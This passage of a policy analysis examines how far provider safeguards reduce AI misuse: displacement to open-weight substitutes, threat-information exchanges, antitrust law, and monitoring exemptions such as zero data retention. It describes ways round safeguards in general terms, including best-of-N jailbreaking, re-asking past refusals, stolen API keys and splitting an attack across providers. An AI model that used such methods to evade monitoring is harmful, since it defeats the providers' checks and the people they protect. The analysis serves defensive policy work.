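The 26% is the share of observations in which displacement appeared, so it is not an estimate of s. The review is still good evidence that not everyone who meets an obstacle finds a way around it. Displacement is probably a bigger problem for AI than the review suggests, because a burglar has to find and learn a new neighbourhood, while opening an account with another chatbot takes minutes. For casual misuse, a working value of 0.2 to 0.5 for s seems reasonable until somebody measures it. For an organised group, it is safer to assume that nearly all will move.

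### How well the substitute serves them

Open-weight models set a lower bound on g. Even if every provider joined a safeguard and applied it perfectly, someone could still misuse a downloaded model, so it matters how far these models lag behind the best closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model overall had not been significantly better. Open-weight models lagged by four months on average, or six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the earlier model. Epoch had previously found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so by this measure the gap has not been closing.

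Epoch warns that the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. The index also omits closed developers' unreleased models, but this matters little for displacement because misusers can't use those models.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in two ways in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched the best closed models of four months earlier. In simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack, it got only as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulations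 weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them, and it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it had trouble carrying out a long plan.

For most of 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking, so the gap had narrowed by July. Later figures don't clearly continue that trend. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a different index. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Outside hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses photos of furniture assembly.

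A lag in months doesn't translate directly into g. Two tests compare models on the same attack and allow a rough conversion.

The evaluation company Vals had models try to break into simulated networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of WIRED's reporting, an OpenAI model available only to approved customers achieved about 81% of its goals, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download achieved 73%. In the harder of two scenarios, which required getting from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's reached 21.

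AISI built a more difficult test, a hardened network with no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-5.6 Sol is a closed model, but it can represent a substitute that is some months behind.

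Dividing the substitute's score by the stronger model's gives a value for g. The last two columns use c = 0.9 and d = 0.8.

| Test | g | Harm averted if half move (s = 0.5) | Harm averted if all move (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals, both scenarios | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Vals, harder scenario | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| AISI's hardened network | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

These values are crude. An attacker who completes 21 of 31 steps may have stolen everything of value, or nothing if the valuable data lies behind the last step. AISI's network also had no human defenders, and its testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Even so, the pattern suggests that being a few months behind can determine whether a misuser succeeds at tasks near the limit of what the newest models can do, but makes little difference on easier tasks.

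For some uses, people refused by a safeguarded model already have a good enough substitute. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Bengio and colleagues found in 2025 that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Mainstream services can meet similar demand. In January 2026, Grok's image generator produced sexualised pictures of real people. For phishing, the substitute doesn't have to be an AI model. OpenAI found no evidence that the malware developers it banned had gained any capability from ChatGPT that they couldn't have obtained from public sources.

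A low price and weak safeguards can also make up for a model's lower capability. In the Vals tests, an attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3, against $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. An attacker could make at least 15 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of the most expensive OpenAI run. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro. The model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with offensive hacking without objection.

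### How long the protection lasts

An estimate of g goes out of date quickly. If nobody outside a safeguard can match a new hacking capability when it appears, g is low. If open-weight models catch up four to seven months later, g for that capability will be close to 1, even if no participant has left and every safeguard works as before.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses. On this view, a safeguard around a new capability is useful even if it only delays misuse, but its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. A six-month delay helps a hospital that repairs its systems within three months much more than one that takes a year.

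The delay may also be longer after a sudden advance. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. It cautioned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month delay does not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps. Three months later, Kimi K3 had still not matched them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model performed significantly below the newest closed models.

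### Is one holdout fatal, or is high coverage enough?

People who argue that one holdout makes the effort pointless assume that s and g are both close to 1. Those who consider high coverage enough assume that at least one of them is close to 0 and that participants stop most of what they see. Each view is right about some actors and uses.

The next table shows the harm averted at 90% coverage. Its values for d, s and g are assumptions chosen to fit the evidence above.

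| | A substitute does the task well (g = 0.9) | The task needs the newest models (g = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Casual misuser (d = 0.8, s = 0.2) | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Organised group (d = 0.5, s = 1) | 0.05 | 0.36 |

The pessimistic view fits an organised group that wants phishing emails, translations or simple malware. Many models can produce these, so blocking the group at nine providers out of ten prevents almost no harm. The view also fits people who already run modified image generators at home, because no provider's safeguards reach them.

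High coverage works much better against casual misusers, such as someone who wants to send an ex-partner threatening messages and drops the idea when a chatbot refuses. Most of them don't look for a substitute, so it hardly matters how good the substitutes are. A holdout still removes some protection, because casual misusers who happen to use it first face no safeguard.

Neither view fits an organised group that needs the newest models, for example to break into a well-defended network. The group will certainly look for an alternative but may not find one that works. Protection then depends mostly on whether every provider with a comparable model takes part. There may be only three or four such providers, so full participation is more realistic among them than across the whole market. Distillation campaigns, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model,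 can also fit this case if the developer wants the answers of one particular model.

A single average over all these cases can mislead, because the people most likely to move may also do the most damage. Consider 90 casual attempts that would each do 1 unit of harm and 10 organised ones that would each do 20, all on tasks that a substitute does well. The safeguard averts 59% of the casual harm, or about 53 of 90 units, and 4.5% of the organised harm, or 9 of 200 units. It averts an average of 54% of the harm per attempt, but only 21% of the total 290 units. Organisers should therefore make a separate estimate for each type of actor and weight the results by harm.

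They should also work with ranges, since nobody knows the four values precisely. For example, if c is between 0.7 and 0.9, d between 0.5 and 0.8, s between 0.3 and 0.9, and g between 0.7 and 0.95, the harm averted is between 0.05 and 0.57. Setting all four parameters to the middle of their ranges gives 0.26, and varying one at a time from there shows which uncertainty matters most.

| Parameter varied | Harm averted at its worst value | Harm averted at its best value |
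|---|---|---|
| s, from 0.9 to 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| d, from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| g, from 0.95 to 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| c, from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

With these ranges, the share of stopped misusers who move to another provider contributes more uncertainty than any other parameter, and it also has the least data. Coverage, which organisers usually announce first, contributes the least uncertainty. A provider could learn more about a scheme's value by following up a few hundred bans with its competitors than by refining its estimate of market shares.

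## Sharing threat information between providers

To find out whether a banned user has moved to a competitor, a provider has to tell that competitor something about the user. A warning can also help the competitor stop the user before they cause harm. But the information may include personal data, details of security weaknesses or commercial secrets, so providers need to agree on what they share and what recipients may do with it.

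### How an item moves through an exchange

A provider might find twelve accounts using the same jailbreak, an input that gets around a model's safeguards, to get help with malware. A well-run exchange would handle this in six steps.

1. Detect and confirm. Automated monitoring raises an alert, and an investigator checks for an innocent explanation, such as an authorised security test.
2. Decide what to share. The investigator separates the jailbreak from the details of the people who used it, because the two need different handling.
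3. Remove personal data. Names and irrelevant parts of conversations stay with the provider. It can replace some identifiers with hashes, short codes computed from the original. Two providers that hash the same email address in the same way get the same code, so they can find a match without exchanging customer lists.
4. Pass it on. The provider adds the date, the strength of the evidence and any limits on use.
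5. Check and act. Each recipient searches its own records, examines any matches and decides whether to repair a safeguard, watch an account or close it.
6. Report back. Recipients tell the first provider whether they found a match or think the flag is wrong, and it corrects or withdraws the item if necessary.

Hashing gives only limited privacy. A recipient could hash a long list of known email addresses and look for matches, so organisers should still treat a hashed address as personal data. Hashing is also limited as a detection tool, because changing a single word in a prompt changes its hash.

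| Item | Example | Reason to share it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | A jailbreak that works on several companies' models | Others can repair their safeguards before anyone exploits it | Attackers gain a tool if it leaks |
| Indicator | A network address or an unusual pattern of requests | Others can search their records for the same campaign | Attackers can change it, so it soon goes out of date |
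| Account identifier | A hashed email address or payment card number | Others can recognise the same person directly | A mistake follows an innocent person to other services |
| Dangerous capability | A test in which a new model gives useful help with a pathogen | Developers of similar models can test for it before release | It can reveal commercial secrets about an unreleased model |

Flaws are the best information to share first. One report can help every recipient, it need not contain personal data, and the fix applies to all users, including those nobody has identified. Account identifiers need the most caution, and they are also easy to evade because a determined user can get a new email address in minutes.

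### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

The Frontier Model Forum runs an exchange of this kind for its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of them signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data.
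- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about who may be responsible and how they operate.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development or hacking, or when a model acts autonomously.

The agreement focuses on severe risks, so it probably wouldn't cover a fraudster who asks a chatbot for fifty fake bank messages. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a narrow scope keeps the information relevant to the teams receiving it. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving monitoring or testing models. For example, a member that learns about a rival's new capability may test its own model for the same danger, but may not use the information to plan a competing product.

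In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on dual-use prompts, which are requests whose answers could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes.

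The exchange has also covered distillation. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. OpenAI confirmed its part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment. US officials reportedly estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit. The companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to cooperate against distillation, but they may not have one to cooperate against misuse that mainly harms the public.

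Even this cooperation is limited. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He blamed concerns about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

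Many providers are outside the exchange. Just Security notes that the Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) or any startups or smaller companies. Mistral AI and the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models are not on its member list either. In February the Forum said it planned to test sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models, and in May it was still working on this. The travel agencies and other businesses that build on these models are also outside the exchange.

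The Forum says that the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but neither its progress report nor its later brief gives figures for items shared, accounts closed or harm prevented. Outsiders can't tell from these documents whether the exchange prevents much misuse or mainly helps researchers share findings.

Lantern is an older exchange that publishes more about its work. The Tech Coalition, an association of technology companies that works against online child sexual abuse, launched it in 2023. Companies use it to share signals such as usernames, email addresses and web links. Signals are only leads, so each recipient has to investigate before it acts. During a pilot, Meta used links from the file-hosting company Mega to remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts. The Tech Coalition also publishes annual counts of signals and of the actions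 companies took in response.

Counts of removals show that recipients act on what they receive, but not how many children the exchange protected or how many offenders opened new accounts. The Forum could publish similar totals without revealing any jailbreaks. The most useful additions would be the share of flags that recipients found to be wrong and the share of banned actors who turned up at another member. The second figure would provide the missing lower bound on displacement.

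### Why detection survives gaps better than bans

Imagine an actor with one account at each of five providers, each of which notices the misuse with probability 0.3. If k providers pool what they find, the probability that at least one of them notices is

1 − 0.7ᵏ.

Participants close the actor's account whenever any participant reports it, while a provider outside the exchange acts only on what it notices itself.

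| Providers in the exchange | Chance that at least one of them notices | Accounts the actor loses on average | Chance that the actor loses all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharing) | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 2.6 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 3.3 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 4.2 | 0.83 |

When two of the five providers leave, the chance of detection falls from 0.83 to 0.66, so the remaining three still learn about most campaigns. But their bans apply only to their own services, and the actor is shut out completely only if both outsiders also notice the misuse on their own. The chance of that falls from 0.83 to 0.06, or to zero if the outsiders ignore misuse altogether.

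An actor that only wants phishing emails can get them with any account it has left. A shared ban could do more against a group that needs one of the newest models, because several of the companies that make those models belong to the Forum. SpaceXAI does not belong, which leaves a gap.

The calculation assumes that each provider's chance of noticing an actor is independent of the others', but someone who hides well from one provider probably hides well from all of them. If half of all actors are careless and each provider notices them with probability 0.55, while the other half are careful and each provider notices them with probability 0.05, the average probability is still 0.3. But five providers together then detect only 60% of actors instead of 83%, and they miss 77% of the careful ones.

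Sharing can also reveal campaigns that no provider would notice alone. Suppose providers investigate only when they can link at least 100 accounts that behave alike. A campaign with 40 accounts at each of five providers would not trigger an investigation at any of them. Two providers that combine their data would see 80 accounts, which is still too few, but three would see 120. This is the threshold safeguard described earlier, and it works only if participants share indicators before they are sure anything is wrong. Sharing this early also increases the risk of accusing the wrong people.

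### When innocent users are flagged

Suppose five providers each independently and wrongly flag 0.1% of innocent users. If all five ban anyone whom any of them has flagged, they exclude 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, of the innocent users they have in common. A programmer or student banned by mistake can then lose access to all five services, rather than losing one and turning to the other four.

Now suppose a million people use all five providers, and 100 of them are misusers. Each provider again has a 0.3 probability of noticing any given misuser. The exchange could choose between several rules.

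| Rule for a shared ban | Misusers excluded, out of 100 | Innocent users excluded |
|---|---|---|
| One flag is enough | 83 | About 5,000 |
| One flag, then a review that is right nine times out of ten | 75 | About 500 |
| Two providers must flag the user independently | 47 | About 10 |

Under the first rule, fewer than 2% of the people the exchange excludes are misusers. Requiring two flags raises this share to more than 80%, but more than half of the misusers keep their access. A review is a reasonable compromise for serious threats, though innocent people still outnumber misusers among those excluded.

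Two flags are weaker evidence if both providers make the same mistake. A security researcher's legitimate requests may look like an attack to every provider, especially if the providers use similar detection software. A second provider may also flag someone only because it heard about the first flag. Recipients should record whether they found evidence of their own, and should never pass on a flag as a new finding.

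Wrongly excluded users also need a way to appeal. The provider that flagged the user has the evidence, so it should review the appeal and send any correction to every recipient. Otherwise a user could win an appeal with one provider and remain banned by the other four.

### Members that take without giving

A member can easily free ride by using other members' reports without producing any. Some members have better reasons for not sharing, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It also advises against rules under which sharing a concern automatically creates a duty to report an incident to the authorities.

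A member that reports nothing can still be valuable if it acts on other members' reports. In the example with five providers, if one stops reporting but still acts on reports, the chance that the actor loses all five accounts falls only from 0.83 to 0.76. If that provider leaves the exchange, the chance falls to 0.23. Organisers should therefore be cautious about expelling a member for contributing too little, at least if it acts on the reports it receives. Some members must still report for the exchange to work.

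Organisers could require a minimum number of reports, but this would encourage members to submit trivial ones. The Forum's brief already warns about "low-value noise", information without the context that recipients need to use it. Organisers would do better to count reports that other members confirm or use, and to expect fewer from small providers than from large ones.

Old reports create a similar problem. If half of the network addresses that attackers use pass to other customers each month, an address has only a 12.5% chance of still belonging to the attacker after three months. By then, a member that still blocks it is much more likely to stop an innocent customer. Each indicator should have an expiry date, which the exchange extends only when a member sees the attacker use that indicator again. A description of how a group works usually stays useful for longer than a list of its addresses.

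### Antitrust law and liability

Competitors that agree to restrict a service can raise prices or keep out rivals, even if they present the agreement as a safety measure. US courts treat some such agreements as illegal in themselves. They judge others by the "rule of reason", examining the harm to competition and the arguments in the agreement's favour.

Sharing technical information about threats carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce US antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement dealt with information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers or business plans. By that standard, a jailbreak is fairly safe to share. A report on an unreleased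 model's abilities is riskier, and so is an account identifier, because it concerns a customer.

Officials disagree with some companies about whether AI needs an antitrust exemption. In September 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. His statement weakens the claim that antitrust law prevents cooperation, but he was speaking about safety in general, not specifically about measures against distillation.

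New guidance from the two antitrust agencies would help cautious company lawyers. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. In September 2026, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any leading developer with a specific concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts it consulted opposed a formal exemption, while many thought guidance would be useful. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Such agreements raise harder antitrust questions than exchanging jailbreaks does, so the experts' opposition to an exemption is less relevant to ordinary threat sharing.

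Guidance would not stop private parties or state governments from suing, so a Just Security article argues for legislation. Its authors contributed to the bill they recommend, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026. The bill would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information in good faith to reduce certain serious AI risks, including help with weapons, loss of control over AI, and distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it met these conditions. It would also need internal controls to limit other uses of the information it received.

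The bill would leave two important gaps for collective safeguards. Ordinary fraud is not among its listed risks. The exemption for sharing information does not permit boycotts, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone, so an agreement to ban every flagged user could still be illegal. A separate clause would let companies agree to limit the use of AI in order to reduce the listed risks, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. It is unclear whether that clause would cover a shared list of banned users.

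Antitrust is only one legal risk. A wrongly flagged user might sue a provider for defamation or breach of privacy, and the bill offers no protection against such claims. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies privacy and liability protections and an antitrust exemption when they share information about cyber threats. It could cover a network address from a hacking campaign, but it wasn't written for risks such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

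Even those protections are temporary. The 2015 law lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in 2026, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) recounts. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House voted to extend the law through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, but a Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed in July. Senator Rand Paul also insists that a long-term renewal include a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

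The Schiff and Banks proposal may depend on the same defence bill. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that lawmakers had added the proposal to the bill.

For now, providers can reduce their legal risk by following Mondaq's advice to define the cooperation narrowly, keep commercially sensitive information out of it and make their own decisions. Members can warn one another about a user, but each should decide separately whether to close that person's account. This gives wrongly flagged users some protection, because other providers don't automatically repeat one provider's mistake. However, a real offender may keep an account with a member that judges the evidence differently.

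## Customers and users who are exempt from monitoring

A provider that receives a warning about a campaign searches its own records for a match. It has few records for some customers because it has agreed not to keep their prompts and the model's answers. These exemptions lower coverage even when every provider takes part.

### What monitoring needs

A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "harmless" and "possible malware", can check each request as it arrives without storing anything. But some misuse can be detected only by looking at several requests together. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example from OpenAI, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. A system administrator might ask either question,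 but the two together suggest an attack.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. The successful version may look harmless, but the failed ones before it reveal the attack. An account's history can also show a sudden change in behavior, such as when a marketing firm starts scanning other companies' networks.

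Human reviewers deal with the unclear cases. At Microsoft, AI models normally review suspicious samples first, and authorised employees look at them if necessary. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

A provider that keeps no text can't connect one request with the next or check past conversations when a competitor sends a warning. It also can't find a new jailbreak in an old conversation and share it with other providers, so its exemptions can weaken their protection too.

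### The current exemptions

The strongest exemption is zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after processing a request. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells other developers' models through its Bedrock service, where it sets its own rules.

| Route | Who qualifies | Checks that remain | Most capable models |
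|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ZDR | Business customers that OpenAI approves | Automated checks of each request, and human review of images that may show child sexual abuse | Not excluded in general, but OpenAI can withdraw the exemption for a particular customer and model |
| Anthropic, ZDR | Organisations that Anthropic approves | Automated checks, and storage of flagged conversations for up to two years | Excluded, with exceptions |
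| Microsoft Azure, modified abuse monitoring | Customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme | Automated review may continue, without storage or human review | Some have stricter criteria |
| Claude models on Bedrock | Everyone for older models such as Opus 4.8, and approved customers for newer ones | Anthropic's real-time classifiers on its newest models | Excluded, with exceptions |

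When OpenAI withdraws a customer's exemption, it may keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that nobody reads unless the law requires it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep the content that its classifiers flag and let staff review it.

Some customers become exempt from OpenAI's normal monitoring for reasons unrelated to secrecy. For instance, a company that wants OpenAI to store its data in Canada or Japan must first obtain ZDR or a similar control. If OpenAI dropped this requirement, more customers would remain under normal monitoring.

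Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists six models that require 30 days of data storage: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company is temporarily letting eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Real-time classifiers still check this traffic, and Anthropic can end the arrangement if it finds misuse.

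Strict rules make the most sense for the newest models, because people who want to misuse them may have no good substitute. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one distillation case. That is only weak evidence for the storage rule, because Fable 5 came out in June and has stronger safeguards against misuse.

When customers use a model through a cloud reseller, its developer may not see any of their prompts. Microsoft states that prompts on Azure are not available to OpenAI. When Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let Anthropic keep and review their data, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now states in *Data retention* that the data stays with AWS and that AWS carries out any human review itself. This suits customers who already trust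 AWS, but an attacker who splits a project between Bedrock and Anthropic's own service leaves each company with only part of the evidence.

### Why the size of the exempt group misleads

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts and exempts 5,000 of them, or 5%, from monitoring. If 0.1% of the monitored accounts belong to misusers, that is 95 accounts. If exempt accounts are ten times as likely as monitored ones to belong to misusers, 50 of them do, which is 34% of the 145 misuser accounts in total. If vetting instead makes exempt accounts only a fifth as likely as monitored ones to belong to misusers, one of them does, which is about 1% of the 96 in total.

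In general, if e is the exempt share of accounts and r is how many times as likely an exempt account is to belong to a misuser, the exempt group's share of misusers is

e · r / (e · r + 1 − e).

| Accounts exempt | Misusers in the exempt group, r = 0.2 | r = 1 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 71% |

The conditions for an exemption matter more than the number granted. A provider that exempts a fifth of its customers after careful vetting can leave fewer misusers unmonitored than one that exempts 1% on terms that attract misusers.

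How much exemptions reduce blocking depends on which checks still apply to exempt accounts. If the provider stops 80% of attempts from monitored accounts and 30% from exempt ones, it stops 63% overall when r is 10 and 79% when r is 0.2.

Nobody has published a value for r. Microsoft requires customers to have an account team or be in an eligible programme, which favours customers it already knows, and Anthropic's customers apply through its sales team. An ordinary fraudster would struggle to pass as a bank, so r is probably below 1 for petty crime. A state-backed group with a convincing front company might have less trouble.

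The share of accounts that are exempt can also understate the share of use that is exempt, because a bank with 40,000 employees may have only one account. An exempt business may also serve the public. OpenAI makes exempt customers responsible for their users' conduct, but if a travel agency with ZDR puts a chatbot on its website, OpenAI has vetted the agency but not the people who use the chatbot. Limiting an exemption to internal applications, as Anthropic generally does for Fable, avoids most of this problem.

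### Stolen and resold access

Someone who steals an exempt customer's API key can use the exemption without being vetted. An API key is a string of characters that software sends with each request to identify the account, and anyone who has the key can use the account. In the example above, vetting left one misuser among 5,000 exempt accounts. If criminals steal the keys to 49 other exempt accounts, the exempt group again contains 34% of all misusers.

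A customer may have little control over whether its AI keys are stolen. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used a stolen key for about three weeks, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report. They took a victim's keys from the victim's software suppliers, so even a careful customer could have lost them. Besides breaking into the French retail chain, they used one key to probe an identity platform and continue an attack on a nonprofit. One of them also used it to work on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

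Three weeks is shorter than the usual 30-day storage period, so a provider with normal logs could still reconstruct such an operation from the beginning. For an exempt customer, the provider might have only the requests that its classifiers had flagged.

Leaked keys are also easy to collect in bulk. One of the same operators downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found sellers on criminal forums offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through brokered keys. Sophos has not validated many of the forum claims, but the offers quickly attracted interest. If several buyers share one key, their requests appear in the same account history, which makes it harder to tell who sent which request. Closing the account stops the buyers only until the broker supplies another key.

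Providers can limit this damage without reading prompts. They can issue keys that expire quickly or work only from the customer's own network. They also need to count use for billing, so they can warn a customer whose use suddenly triples. A thief who stays within the customer's normal volume would not trigger this warning.

### The case for exemptions

Some organisations have no right to let a provider read their data, which Microsoft cites as a reason for modified monitoring. A law firm, for example, can't give up its clients' confidentiality to help a provider detect malware more accurately. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers must control who sees privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They also have to notify their own customers and change contracts when they add another company that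 stores their data.

Trade secrets are another concern, since programmers send source code to AI models and manufacturers may send designs for unannounced products. Even an honest provider can be hacked, and Sophos has seen claims that attackers capture AI prompts and outputs along with other data. A provider can prevent leaks of this data from its logs by not storing it.

Individuals also fear surveillance. A journalist may want to protect a source, and someone with an embarrassing illness may not ask about it if a stranger could read the question. A court could also order a provider to hand over its logs. Yet individuals generally can't get these exemptions. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention has never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, and Anthropic's consumer plans don't offer it either.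 A person who wants privacy from the provider can still run an open-weight model at home.

These are strong arguments against letting a provider's employees read sensitive text or keep it for long, but weaker ones against automated checks that don't show the text to anyone outside the customer's organisation.

### Designs that keep some protection

Competition has pushed providers towards such checks. Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule in June 2026 and, as Channel Insider reports, acknowledged that it would be unpopular with customers used to ZDR. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing. Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. Both are designed to look for patterns across requests, which ordinary ZDR doesn't allow.

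The simplest design stores only the classifier's result. Anthropic keeps these results for zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers even though it doesn't keep their prompts. Many flags in an hour can reveal best-of-N jailbreaking, but disguised requests are harder to detect. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of a customer's normal requests and 2% of an attacker's. After 50 requests, the expected counts are 0.5 and 1 flags, which are too close to tell apart. After 5,000, they are 50 and 100, which the provider can tell apart if it knows the customer's normal rate. Without the prompts, the provider still can't check whether the flags were right.

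Aggregate analysis hides individuals by grouping similar conversations and showing analysts only the groups that contain, say, at least 50 accounts. A provider could learn that a new type of scam is spreading and train a classifier to recognise it. But the provider couldn't identify the people responsible, and wouldn't see a campaign that used only twelve accounts. The software also has to process each conversation before it is deleted, so some customers may object even to aggregate analysis.

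In the third design, the customer holds the logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains how this works in Private Safety Processing:

1. The customer keeps its prompts and answers in storage that it controls.
2. OpenAI's automated system looks for patterns across related interactions.
3. If it finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity.
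4. OpenAI decides whether to act, and the customer can share the text if it wants to appeal.

Anthropic's system also analyses logs in the customer's own cloud storage, where it looks for signs of stolen keys, among other things. Its alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff review them. This works well when the customer is the victim of a thief or a dishonest employee and wants to stop them, but if the customer is a front company, the alert warns the offender. OpenAI's staff at least learn that something happened, though they can't read the evidence. Neither company's announcement reports how much misuse its system catches.

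The table compares these designs with ordinary logs that a few approved employees can read.

| Design | Repeated jailbreak attempts | Attack split into harmless-looking tasks | Stolen key | Customer is the misuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps full logs | Good | Good | Good if the thief behaves differently from the owner | Good |
| Provider keeps only flags | Good if the classifier recognises many attempts | Poor | Poor unless the thief triggers flags | Poor if requests look harmless |
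| Aggregate analysis | Shows that a method is spreading | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Customer holds the logs | Good | Good | Good, because the customer wants to know | Depends on what the provider learns |

Customer-held logs are a reasonable condition for well-known organisations with confidential data, but a poor one for customers whose identity is uncertain. Providers can also require such logs from customers who want riskier capabilities. On Bedrock, for example, Anthropic opens its programme for vetted security work only to customers that use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

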